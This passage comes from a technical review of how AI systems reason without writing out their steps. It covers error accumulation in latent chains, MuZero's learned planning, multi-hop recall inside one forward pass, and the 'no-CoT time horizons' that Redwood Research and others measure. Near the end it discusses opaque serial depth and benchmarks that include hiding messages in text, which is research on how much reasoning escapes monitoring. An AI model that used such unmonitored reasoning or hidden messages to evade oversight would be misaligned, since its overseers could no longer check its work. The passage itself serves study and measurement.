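Zou and colleagues state this as an equality, but their proof gives only an upper bound, because it replaces the actual stretch at each step with the largest possible one. After six steps, the bound is 2.6 times the squared error of a single step when *L* = 0.8, 6 times when *L* = 1 and 18 times when *L* = 1.2. When *L* = 0.8, the bound levels off at 2.8 times as the chain gets longer. The theorem shows only that nothing resets the error, not that latent chains must break down. It also leaves out attention to the question and to earlier thoughts.

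The experiments used GPT-2 with six latent steps. The starting point was a pair of results from the original Coconut paper:

| | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| ProsQA (logic puzzles with many possible routes) | 77.5% | 97.0% |

Zou and colleagues then added random noise of increasing strength. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the model that writes out its steps stayed flat at first and then dropped sharply, as we would expect if choosing tokens filters out small noise. The latent model began to get worse at the lowest noise levels. The noise hurt it less on ProsQA than on GSM8K.

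The comparison favours written reasoning, because the noise entered the two models at different places. In the written model, the researchers added it after the last layer, where it could affect only the choice of token. In the latent model, they added it to the vector that started the next pass. The test sets were also small (330 and 300 questions), with a single random seed. More importantly, a network running normally has no added noise. Its errors come from flaws in what it has learned, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of the 8.8-point gap on GSM8K comes from those errors building up.

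Zou and colleagues also link robustness to the probability of the model's top token. If that probability is 0.99, the token's score must be at least 4.6 above the next one, which leaves plenty of room for noise. At 0.6, the guaranteed gap is only 0.4. In an example from GSM8K, the latent model's top probability was between 0.2 and 0.5. The formula gives no minimum gap at 0.5 or below, so this doesn't prove the model was fragile. A token with a probability of 0.4 could still have a large lead if the remaining probability were spread over thousands of others.

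### Writing only some of the steps

A model that mixes the two kinds of step gives a better test. In the system built by Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, a small extra network decides at each step whether to write a token or feed back the hidden state. The training examples kept the fifth of the tokens in each written step that a separate model rated most important. On GSM8K, with the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, the results were:

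| | Accuracy | Average steps, written and latent |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 33.2% | 8.0 |
| Mixed | 44.2% | 11.5 |
| Fully written | 49.4% | 28.3 |

The mixed model also lost less accuracy than Coconut when Zhou and colleagues added noise to the hidden states. Accuracy also depended on which tokens were written. In a comparison on another model, Coconut averaged 62.0% over four test sets, while writing the least important tokens gave 62.1%, random tokens 64.1% and the most important tokens 65.4%. This makes sense if writing a token can only remove errors from the information that token expresses, since writing "the" would then not correct a slightly inaccurate representation of the number 24.

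Cleaning up a vector in this way requires a fixed list of options, but the options don't have to be words. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a method that converts latent states into discrete latent tokens. These tokens are meant to be interpretable to people, but the error correction would work just as well if they weren't.

Theory from robotics also suggests that discrete steps are safer. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study a learner that copies an expert from recordings alone. Its error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps when actions are discrete, but can grow exponentially when they are continuous, even in a physical system that damps disturbances by itself. One reason is that a learner can match a discrete action exactly but can only approximate a continuous one.

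The exponential result applies to smooth, deterministic learners. The problem goes away if the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations around the expert's usual path, which may also be why adding noise during training helped the nine-step chain in the HOL Light experiment.

### What a written mistake costs

Choosing a token removes small errors but makes larger ones worse. If the correct number is 24 but noise gives 25 a slightly higher score, the next pass receives the embedding of 25, and nothing in that input shows that the choice was close. The rest of the solution may then build on the wrong number.

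In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly wrong text affects later reasoning. They gave 11 models problems from eight tasks, each with one or two failed solutions, and told the models to check these before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%. On ten hard problems from a mathematics competition, one wrong solution reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%.

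Models that were shown a failed solution seemed to copy its structure. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers to make 24, so researchers can represent each solution as a small tree of operations and compare the trees. The models' new solutions were closer to the failed one than solutions written from scratch were, even when the prompt warned that the failed solution was wrong.

These were entire failed attempts, often by other models, so the results may not apply to a single error in the middle of a chain. The running totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiment are closer to that case. Neither study tested whether a wrong vector would do as much harm as a written error.

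Choosing a token can also discard a good alternative that a continuous thought could in principle keep. The ProsQA results fit this idea. Latent reasoning scored 97.0%, while written reasoning scored 77.5%, barely above the 76.7% for answering without reasoning. Written reasoning may have helped so little because the model committed to one route too early.

But high accuracy doesn't prove that the vectors hold several routes. *MUX* (2026), a paper on a related method, cites both theoretical work on such parallel search and evidence that models trained mainly on final answers often learn shortcuts instead.

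### When each effect wins

Writing a step down as a token removes both noise and lower-ranked alternatives, so whether it helps depends on which matters more for the task. Arithmetic usually has one right value at each step, so committing to that value loses little. How exact the result must be probably also explains why continuous vectors failed in Zhou and Li's test but remained useful in the HOL Light experiment.

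Some networks damp errors as they chain steps. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) reports that transformers trained on multi-step problems reached a state where each step amplified errors less than the one before. *STEPQuant* (2026) studies language models that carry a memory vector from token to token. When the researchers added one small rounding error to the memory, its average effect dropped below 5% of its initial size after 128 steps. But with simple rounding at every step, the model's predictions kept getting worse over some 64,000 tokens.

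A chain can become inaccurate even when each step shrinks earlier errors, if the steps also have a consistent bias. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) tested networks that predict how physical systems change and found that stretch did not fully explain their long-run errors, partly because of such bias.

A step can also shrink differences too much. If it pulls a slightly wrong vector toward the right one in every direction, it also pulls the vectors of two different problems toward each other. Unless the network receives the question again as input, it will eventually be unable to distinguish the problems. A good step has to shrink only the differences that don't affect the answer, and a single value of *L* can't describe that.

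The *pᵏ* model assumes that mistakes are permanent, but a model that writes its steps down can check and correct them. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, wrong totals in the record did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Under the *pᵏ* model, that means about one uncorrected error in 10,000 additions.

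A mistake can still influence a model after the model has found it. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged an earlier solution to be wrong. Its accuracy on the competition problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, below the 51.9% it achieved without seeing a wrong solution. Li and colleagues remove the old text. When their system estimates that too much uncertainty has built up, the model writes a short summary and continues from only the summary and the original question. It solved 76.4% of the tasks in RULER, a test of work with long texts, about three times as many as one earlier method.

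A latent chain leaves no text to correct or delete. An outside program can check the chain only if its steps follow known rules, as they do in the HOL Light experiment. Coconut's steps follow no known rules, so an error in the third thought, for example, may go unnoticed until the model gives a wrong answer.

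## Planning in games with a learned model: MuZero

Chess programs normally look ahead by using the rules to play out moves and replies on an internal board, then evaluating the positions they reach. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, worked this way, with a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. MuZero instead looks ahead in latent space, without being given the rules, and is an early example of chained latent predictions being used for demanding tasks at scale. Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in a 2019 preprint and a 2020 *Nature* paper. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games.

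### Three learned functions

MuZero consists of three neural networks that train together:

- The representation function, *s*⁰ = *h*(observations), produces the first hidden state. Its input is the last eight board positions in Go and the last 32 frames in Atari games.
- The dynamics function, (*rᵏ*, *sᵏ*) = *g*(*sᵏ*⁻¹, *aᵏ*), takes a hidden state and a possible move. It predicts the next hidden state and the reward, meaning any points scored.
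- The prediction function, (*pᵏ*, *vᵏ*) = *f*(*sᵏ*), gives a policy, which is a probability for each move, and a value, which is the expected result from there on.

In the earlier notation, *h* is the encoder *E* and *g* is the learned step *F*. The move is the second input to *g*, as the rewrite rule was to *F* in the HOL Light experiment.

The hidden state has ample room for a Go position. It holds 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points, over 92,000 in all, while fewer than 600 bits can record where the stones are. But the hidden state only has to support good predictions, so it need not contain the full position. In a video game, it can leave out decoration on the screen.

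A model is value-equivalent if it predicts the right values, whatever its states contain. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, reducing a variant of MuZero's loss brings the model closer to value equivalence. The result applies only to the policy that produced the training games.

### One branch of a search

MuZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new one. It then applies *g* once to get a hidden state for the new move, evaluates that state with *f*, and updates the average value of every move along the path.

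Suppose it is Black's turn in Go, and *f*(*s*⁰) gives move A a probability of 0.5 and move B 0.3. With invented values, the first three simulations might run as follows:

| Simulation | New latent step | Black's chance of winning there | Average for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Black plays A | *s*¹ = *g*(*s*⁰, A) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2: White replies X | *s*² = *g*(*s*¹, X) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3: Black plays C | *s*³ = *g*(*s*², C) | 0.70 | 0.60 |

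The third evaluation is of a position three moves ahead. MuZero computed *s*³ from *s*², and *s*² from *s*¹, without predicting what the board would look like after any of the three moves.

To decide which move to follow next, the search picks the one with the highest score:

*Q*(*a*) + 1.25 · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the move's average value so far, *P*(*a*) is its probability under the policy, *N*(*a*) is how often the search has tried it, and *N* is the total for all moves from that state. The factor 1.25 rises very slowly with *N*, and MuZero also rescales *Q*, which this example omits. After three simulations, A scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87. B has no average yet and scores 0.65 from the second term alone, so the fourth simulation follows A again. B's score grows each time the search picks another move. If A's average stayed at 0.60, the sixth simulation would try B.

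MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 per search in Atari. It then chooses a real move according to how often the search tried each one.

### Training on chains of five steps

For each training example, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game, encodes it with *h*, and applies *g* five times using the moves that the players actually made. At each step *k*, the loss compares three predictions with what the record shows:

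loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(*uₖ*, *rᵏ*) + ℓᵛ(*zₖ*, *vᵏ*) + ℓᵖ(*πₖ*, *pᵏ*)]

The reward *rᵏ* should match the points actually scored, *uₖ*. The value *vᵏ* should match *zₖ*, which is the final result in board games and, in Atari, the rewards over the next ten steps plus an estimate of those that follow. The policy *pᵏ* should match *πₖ*, the proportions in which the search tried each move at that point. Since the search usually chooses better moves than the policy alone, the policy improves by imitating it.

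The correction for an error at step five passes back through all five applications of *g* and into *h*. During training, *g* regularly receives its own imperfect outputs and learns to produce states that remain useful several moves later, whereas the networks in the HOL Light experiment trained only on single rewrites. MuZero also rescales every hidden state to values between 0 and 1, which limits how far an error can grow.

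This loss never compares *s*³ with the state that *h* would compute from the real position three moves later. EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, adds this comparison as a latent consistency loss, which resembles the distance loss in the HOL Light experiment. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports much worse results without this loss in every game tested. When there is little experience to learn from, rewards alone may provide too little information about what each move does, whereas every recorded frame provides a target for the consistency loss.

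### Searching for longer than in training

In Go, a search of 800 simulations took about 0.1 seconds. The trained MuZero kept getting stronger as Schrittwieser and colleagues increased its search time to 10 seconds per move. Its strength stayed close to that of AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator and the same amount of time. In Atari, the average score rose slightly as the number of simulations increased to about 100, twice the number used in training, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

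Chains grow much more slowly than the number of simulations, because most of the extra simulations explore alternatives. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained smaller versions of MuZero on five games. In Go on a 9×9 board and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the average depth was about 15 moves with 400 simulations and 30 with over 10,000. These depths are three and six times the length of the chains in training.

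Their results for long searches were similar to the original ones. More simulations made the Go and Gomoku programs stronger and made no difference in Pong, but using thousands of simulations reduced scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

### Turning hidden states back into boards

Guei and colleagues added a decoder that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden states to see what those states contained. The decoded Go and Gomoku boards were accurate after a few latent steps, but many stones were blurred after 20. In Atari, small moving objects such as the ball in Pong became unclear much sooner. When the researchers ran the chain through a whole game, the decoded boards still roughly followed the real game, but the Atari screens stayed close to the real ones for only about five steps, the length used in training.

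Training the decoder with the rest of the system may have made the hidden states retain more of the observation than they do in an ordinary MuZero. The decoder didn't consistently help or harm play.

MuZero checks legality only for the first move of a search. In Gomoku, Guei and colleagues found search branches where a player put a stone on an occupied point or where play continued after someone had won. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurred, but the predicted value stayed accurate for about ten steps after the end of the game. The hidden state had lost much of the board but kept the result, which is what matters for choosing a move.

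*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the predictions that MuZero is trained to make. It compared the sum of the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of moves with the true sum, in Breakout and two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The error was close to zero for short sequences but grew steadily with length, even though no sequence was longer than the chains in training.

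The model was also less accurate for moves that MuZero rarely chose. In the two control tasks, models saved early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the better strategies the same agent learned later. This limits what planning can discover, because the search will avoid a good strategy if the model wrongly predicts a low reward for it.

### Why the search can tolerate errors

Part of the answer is that the search averages many predictions. In Go, Guei and colleagues found much smaller errors in values averaged over 15 or 30 steps than in single predictions, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. They argue that if the errors average to zero, the search will still settle on the best move given enough simulations. This depends on the errors cancelling, and in Pong averaging made no real difference, although the errors there stayed within limits. A bias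 that raises the values of all moves equally would do little harm, since the search only compares moves, but a bias towards one bad move could mislead the search however long it ran.

The policy also keeps the search close to action sequences like those seen in training. When He et al. replaced it with equal probabilities for all moves, planning with the learned model failed completely in Breakout and the landing task. The test was severe because they also replaced the learned value function with random play inside the model, for up to 128 steps in the landing task. With the policy restored, planning improved on the policy's own choices in the two control tasks but not in Breakout.

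He et al. suspect that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a better internal representation of values and policies, and less by helping it find new strategies. That may be true of the tasks they tested, but it doesn't fit Go well, because longer searches made MuZero much stronger there.

### Starting again from a fresh observation

After each real move, MuZero observes the new position, encodes it with *h* and begins another search. A Go game of 200 moves may involve 160,000 simulations, but errors do not carry over from one search to the next. In the error bound, *eₖ* returns to the error *h* makes in encoding the real board, so the chains only need to be good enough to choose the next move.

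This remedy requires something new to observe. A language model working on Natalia's problem can reread the question, but rereading won't reveal whether an intermediate result of 24 was right.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that predicts how an encoded camera image will change when a robot arm moves. The model searches for movements that should bring the encoded image closer to an encoded goal image, carries out the first one, and plans again from a new camera image. It was trained on chains of only two steps, and in tests against a video-generating model it planned just one step ahead. Given intermediate goal images, it moved a cup to its target in 80% of trials and a box in 65%.

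To measure how much new observations help, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, had a similar model control a simulated robot arm in 16 tasks. One version saw only the first image and then planned from its own predictions for up to 100 steps. The other observed the result of every step. Their success rates were:

| | First image only | New image after every step |
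|---|---|---|
| Looking 5 steps ahead | 23% | 30% |
| Looking 30 steps ahead | 36% | 52% |

Observation helped less than one might expect, especially with the shorter look-ahead. When Alrasheed and colleagues provided intermediate goals five steps away, taken from an expert's solution, success with five-step planning rose from 30% to 76%.

Even when the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, replaced the learned model, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from 5 to 20 steps away, so inaccurate prediction was not the main problem. The planner chose actions by how close the predicted state came to the target, but the right action can temporarily increase that distance, as when a gripper has to move around an object before grasping it.

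Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found the same weakness in a simple simulated world of two rooms joined by a door. After 15 latent steps, the prediction error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. But planning reached 94% of nearby goals and only 26% of distant ones, because the distance between vectors stopped increasing once the real distance was large. When Singh kept the same model but replaced vector distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal, success on distant goals rose to 98%.

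The same change raised success only from 14% to 34% on another model whose predictions were less accurate, so prediction error still matters. Both studies are consistent with Choudhary's finding for Lean proofs, where accurate prediction of the next state didn't lead to a good search. MuZero has an advantage here because its value function learns to predict the final result rather than measure resemblance to a goal.

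### Longer chains in newer models

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses latent chains to train an agent rather than to choose its moves. The system, Dreamer 4, first learns from recorded play of the video game Minecraft how encoded frames change with each action. It then starts from recorded moments, continues the game in latent space, and improves its policy there by trial and error. When it plays the real game, it chooses actions based on real frames.

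Without any practice in the real game, Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long sessions. Experienced players need about 24,000 actions to obtain one, and no earlier agent had done so by learning from recordings alone.

Each prediction can use the previous 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play. To limit drift, Dreamer 4 trains on noisy versions of the encoded frames and learns to predict the clean ones. While generating, it adds a little noise to its own past frames so that it relies less on their exact details. Its predictions are still inconsistent over longer periods, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. Unlike MuZero's hidden states, the encoded frames come from an encoder trained to reconstruct the picture, so researchers can decode them and watch what the agent practised on.

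Taking fewer, longer steps can also reduce drift. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), one model predicted two seconds of robot movement in 16 short latent steps and another in a single step. The short-step model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the single-step model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds.

*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that on some long robot tasks, predictions from a model of the type Singh studied began to go wrong around step 50 and were badly corrupted by step 100. A new training method kept the predictions much closer to the real outcome.

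*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language by training a small network to predict a language model's next hidden state from the current one and the next token. The token has the same role as a move in MuZero. The small network can then draft several tokens quickly for the full model to check. After training on chains of only two steps, it drafted an average of 4.9 acceptable tokens at a time on text from books, and it made generation up to 3.3 times as fast. When the full model rejects a token, drafting restarts from the full model's hidden state, much as MuZero restarts from a real board. The system decodes a token at every step and uses it to predict the next state, so these are not latent chains in the strict sense.

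## Several steps inside one forward pass

Ordinary language models can also chain steps without writing them down, because later layers can use what earlier layers have computed. Unlike Coconut, they don't feed a vector back to the input, so the whole chain has to fit into one forward pass.

Researchers usually test this with two-hop questions. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother is Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, an intermediate result that appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model that must answer immediately can hold the bridge entity only in its hidden states.

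### Why the number of layers matters

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) traces how a model answers two-step questions, such as who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is. It uses Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into another run of the model, with a prompt that leads the model to describe that state in words. In the early layers, the hidden state at "Imagine" came to represent John Lennon. In the middle layers, that information moved to the last token of the question, and the later layers then identified Yoko Ono as the answer.

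The order matters because each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights and runs only once per forward pass. Suppose a model stores the link from Lennon to Ono in layers 10 to 20. It can use that link if it has identified Lennon by layer 8. But if it identifies him only at layer 25, those layers have already run, and the model may fail the question even though its weights contain both facts. To answer reliably, it would need a second copy of the link in its later layers.

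The number of layers also limits how long a chain can get. If a model has *N* layers and each hop needs at least *m* of them, it can complete at most *N*/*m* dependent hops before it has to produce a token. With 80 layers and 20 per hop, the limit is four. Hops that don't depend on each other can run in parallel, so they don't count toward the limit in the same way.

*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns this into a general measure. It builds on work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who proposed finding the longest path through a model's computation that avoids anything people can interpret, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, a longer prompt adds almost nothing to this path, because layer 25 can draw only on the 24 layers below it, at whatever position. But running the same layers repeatedly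 lengthens the path.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether successive hops line up with successive layers in real models. If they don't, a model may reach some answers by association, without finding the bridge entity, and the number of layers would not limit those answers.

### Looking for the bridge entity

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each hop separately in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer."

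The test for the first hop multiplied the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" by the vocabulary matrix to get a probability for the first token of "Stevie Wonder", the bridge entity. It then repeated this with a song by somebody else, such as "Thriller". In about 70% of cases, the model gave the bridge entity a higher probability when the prompt referred to it, compared with 50% expected by chance.

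To test the second hop, the researchers altered the model's hidden state to strengthen its recall of Stevie Wonder. In 60% of cases, this moved the model's predictions closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The first-hop and second-hop effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

This is modest evidence, because two unrelated effects with these frequencies would coincide in 42% of cases (0.7 × 0.6), so the joint figure adds little to the separate ones. The results also varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of the types, both effects appeared in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models were clearly better at the first hop but not at the second, which Yang and colleagues thought might reflect a basic limitation of the architecture or the training.

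In the 7-billion-parameter model, the signal for the first hop was strongest at the end of its 32 layers, which would leave no layers for a second hop. But the vocabulary matrix is designed to decode the last layer, so this method can easily miss a fact in an earlier layer. That may be why Patchscopes found bridge entities in early layers.

### Remembered answers and composed ones

A correct answer to a two-hop question is weak evidence that the model performed both hops. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that performs both hops finds the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But a model could also pick the United States without working out the year, because Johansson's name often appears near it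 in the training text or because it is a common answer to questions about the Olympics.

The paper therefore proposes removing questions that allow such shortcuts. It also counts only questions for which the model can recall both single facts, so a missing fact can't explain a failure. The model's latent composability is the share of these questions it answers correctly without writing the bridge entity.

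Experiments with invented facts are better controlled because no earlier text can contain the combined answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on fictional facts and asked them two-hop questions about those facts. The models could answer when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they succeeded if the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt, but failed completely if they had learned the facts separately. The researchers called this failure the two-hop curse.

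*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), a revised version of the paper, reports a more positive result. After training on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, models often answered correctly when asked who created Kevin's favourite language. This shows that models can sometimes combine two facts they learned separately. The second fact, who created Python, is real and presumably appeared many times in their ordinary training text. If such repetition makes a fact available in more layers, the result fits the argument about layers, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

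Tests of this kind show that a model has combined facts, but not how. To find out how, researchers have to change the intermediate result inside the model and see whether the answer changes too, as Yang and colleagues did.

### How many hops current models manage

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, used real facts but paired them in ways that ordinary text is unlikely to contain. One question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-hop question might require finding someone's age at death, then the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches that number, and then that state's flower.

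Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. He also left out phrases such as "17th US president", which models may treat almost as another name for Andrew Johnson, turning two hops into one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning.

Without written reasoning, the results were much lower:

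| | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4's scores are the best it achieved with filler, with the question repeated, or with neither. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 at this task. If each hop had succeeded independently 99.7% of the time, as in the *pᵏ* model, Opus 4.5 would have answered over 99% of two-hop questions correctly. It knew nearly all of the facts, so the shortfall must come from failing to join them in a single pass.

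Filler here means the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. They contain no information about the problem, but each gives the model another position where it can compute. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that filler raised Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. Filler adds no layers, so it can't raise the limit on how many dependent steps the model can chain. It probably helps by letting the model look up more facts in parallel, or try the same lookup in several places.

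Two further tests suggest that models have difficulty recalling facts from their weights one after another. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop ones. The model therefore had enough layers for at least some four-hop chains, provided it could copy each result from a table instead of recalling it. Models also did better when they had to add up several unrelated facts, which they can recall in parallel, than when each fact depended on the last.

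Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt started its answers for it, limited them to 20 tokens and marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong. He estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the model's scores.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on a benchmark called n-hop lookup with up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The questions differ from Greenblatt's, so the result doesn't show that Astra could recall ten linked facts from its weights. But it largely contradicts the earlier impression that latent chains stop after two or three hops.

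### A proposed ceiling on accuracy

In *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy on multi-hop questions must collapse beyond a certain difficulty. Their "single pass" is one complete reply of up to 4,096 tokens, which can include a chain of thought, so it may involve thousands of forward passes. The prompt contains all the necessary facts, among many similar but irrelevant statements.

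The argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let β be the uncertainty about the right answer once the question and the context are known, and *C* the entropy of the model's reply. The reply can remove at most *C* bits of the uncertainty. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how often the final answer can be right. With *K* possible answers and accuracy *a*,

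*h*(*a*) + (1 − *a*) log₂(*K* − 1) ≥ β − *C*

where *h*(*a*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *a*, and never exceeds one bit. If all the answers are about equally likely, β is close to log₂ *K*, and the bound simplifies to

*a* ≤ (*C* + 1)/β, or 1 if that is smaller

Wan and colleagues then assume that β grows in proportion to the length of the context, *L*, and exponentially with the number of hops, *n*:

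β = β₀ + α*L*γⁿ⁻¹

Once β passes *C* + 1, the ceiling begins to fall, which they call the accuracy cliff.

The inequality is correct but doesn't fit the task, because the question and the context together determine the answer. The true value of β is therefore zero, and the bound allows perfect accuracy. Wan and colleagues justify a large β by pointing out that the distractors make many answers look plausible, but entropy doesn't measure how hard an answer is to find. Even if 1,000 names were equally likely, β would be only about 10 bits. Given the vocabulary of the Qwen3 models they tested, a reply of 4,096 tokens can hold about 70,000 bits, so reply length doesn't prevent a correct answer.

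The fitted numbers show the same problem. Wan and colleagues fitted β₀, α, γ and *C* to the measured scores separately for each way of prompting. When Qwen3-14B answered directly, the best values were 40, 0.01, 3 and 67.5, with α and γ both at the top of the range they searched. For one hop in a context of 10,000 tokens, these values make β equal to 140 bits, enough for 2¹⁴⁰ equally likely answers. The supposed ceiling on F1, which measures overlap with the right answer and has a maximum of 1, is then 68.5/140, or 0.49, but the model scored 0.91. The curve describes the general decline fairly well, but it is not an upper bound.

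The measurements themselves are more useful than the theory:

| Hops | Direct answer, 500 tokens | Written reasoning, 500 tokens | Direct answer, 10,000 tokens | Written reasoning, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

In the short context, written reasoning stays almost perfect up to four hops, while direct answers fall to 0.26. We would expect this if the number of layers limits direct answers, because a model that writes an intermediate result can start the next hop from its first layer. In the long context, written reasoning fails too, so depth can't be the whole explanation. Picking out the right statement among thousands of similar tokens is also hard. Wan and colleagues raised the average score for two to four hops from 0.73 with ordinary written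 reasoning to 0.86 by asking for one hop at a time and putting each answer into the next question.

### Measuring unwritten reasoning in minutes

Few real tasks have a known number of hops, so *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues at Redwood Research and elsewhere adapted a method from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). The 43 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge, software tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text.

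A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which it succeeds on half the tasks. To find it, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *H* is the horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *H*, *p* is one half. The human times are for a person with a calculator, paper and pencil. Some came from existing data and some from small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of human times.

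Ward and colleagues used prompts written for each benchmark and restrictions on the output format to stop models from writing any reasoning before the answer. Many benchmarks allow only a one-token answer, which leaves no room for intermediate text. Others need a longer answer, such as a program, or several turns of tool use. There, each token the model writes feeds into the next forward pass, so "no CoT" does not always mean a single pass.

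GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to about an hour. Horizons have doubled every 373 days since 2019, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. This growth is about half as fast as METR found on software tasks when models could write out their reasoning. The two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most later progress came from written reasoning. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested only mathematics and found a similar horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5, but a shorter doubling time of nine months.

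The horizon partly reflects memory, because some of the questions ask for facts. It also measures what models can do without writing out their steps, and Ward and colleagues don't claim that current models hide their reasoning. They regard the horizon as a lower bound, because models that have learned to reason in writing may not be used to being told to answer immediately.

### What three minutes does not measure

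The time a person needs for a task doesn't reliably indicate how many latent steps a model needs. A person may take a minute to add six numbers, but a model can recall or combine several of them in parallel. A fact that takes a person a long search to find may be a single lookup for a model that has memorised it. But a short logic puzzle can require many steps that each depend on the last. A task that takes a person three minutes could therefore require a long chain of dependent steps, many parallel calculations with few dependent steps, or mostly recall.

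Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the smallest number of tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve each question. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and horizons were doubling every 437 days. Those tokens can't each correspond to a latent step in a separate layer, because large transformers typically have only around a hundred layers. Much of the text must be grammar, checking or work that the model can do in parallel.

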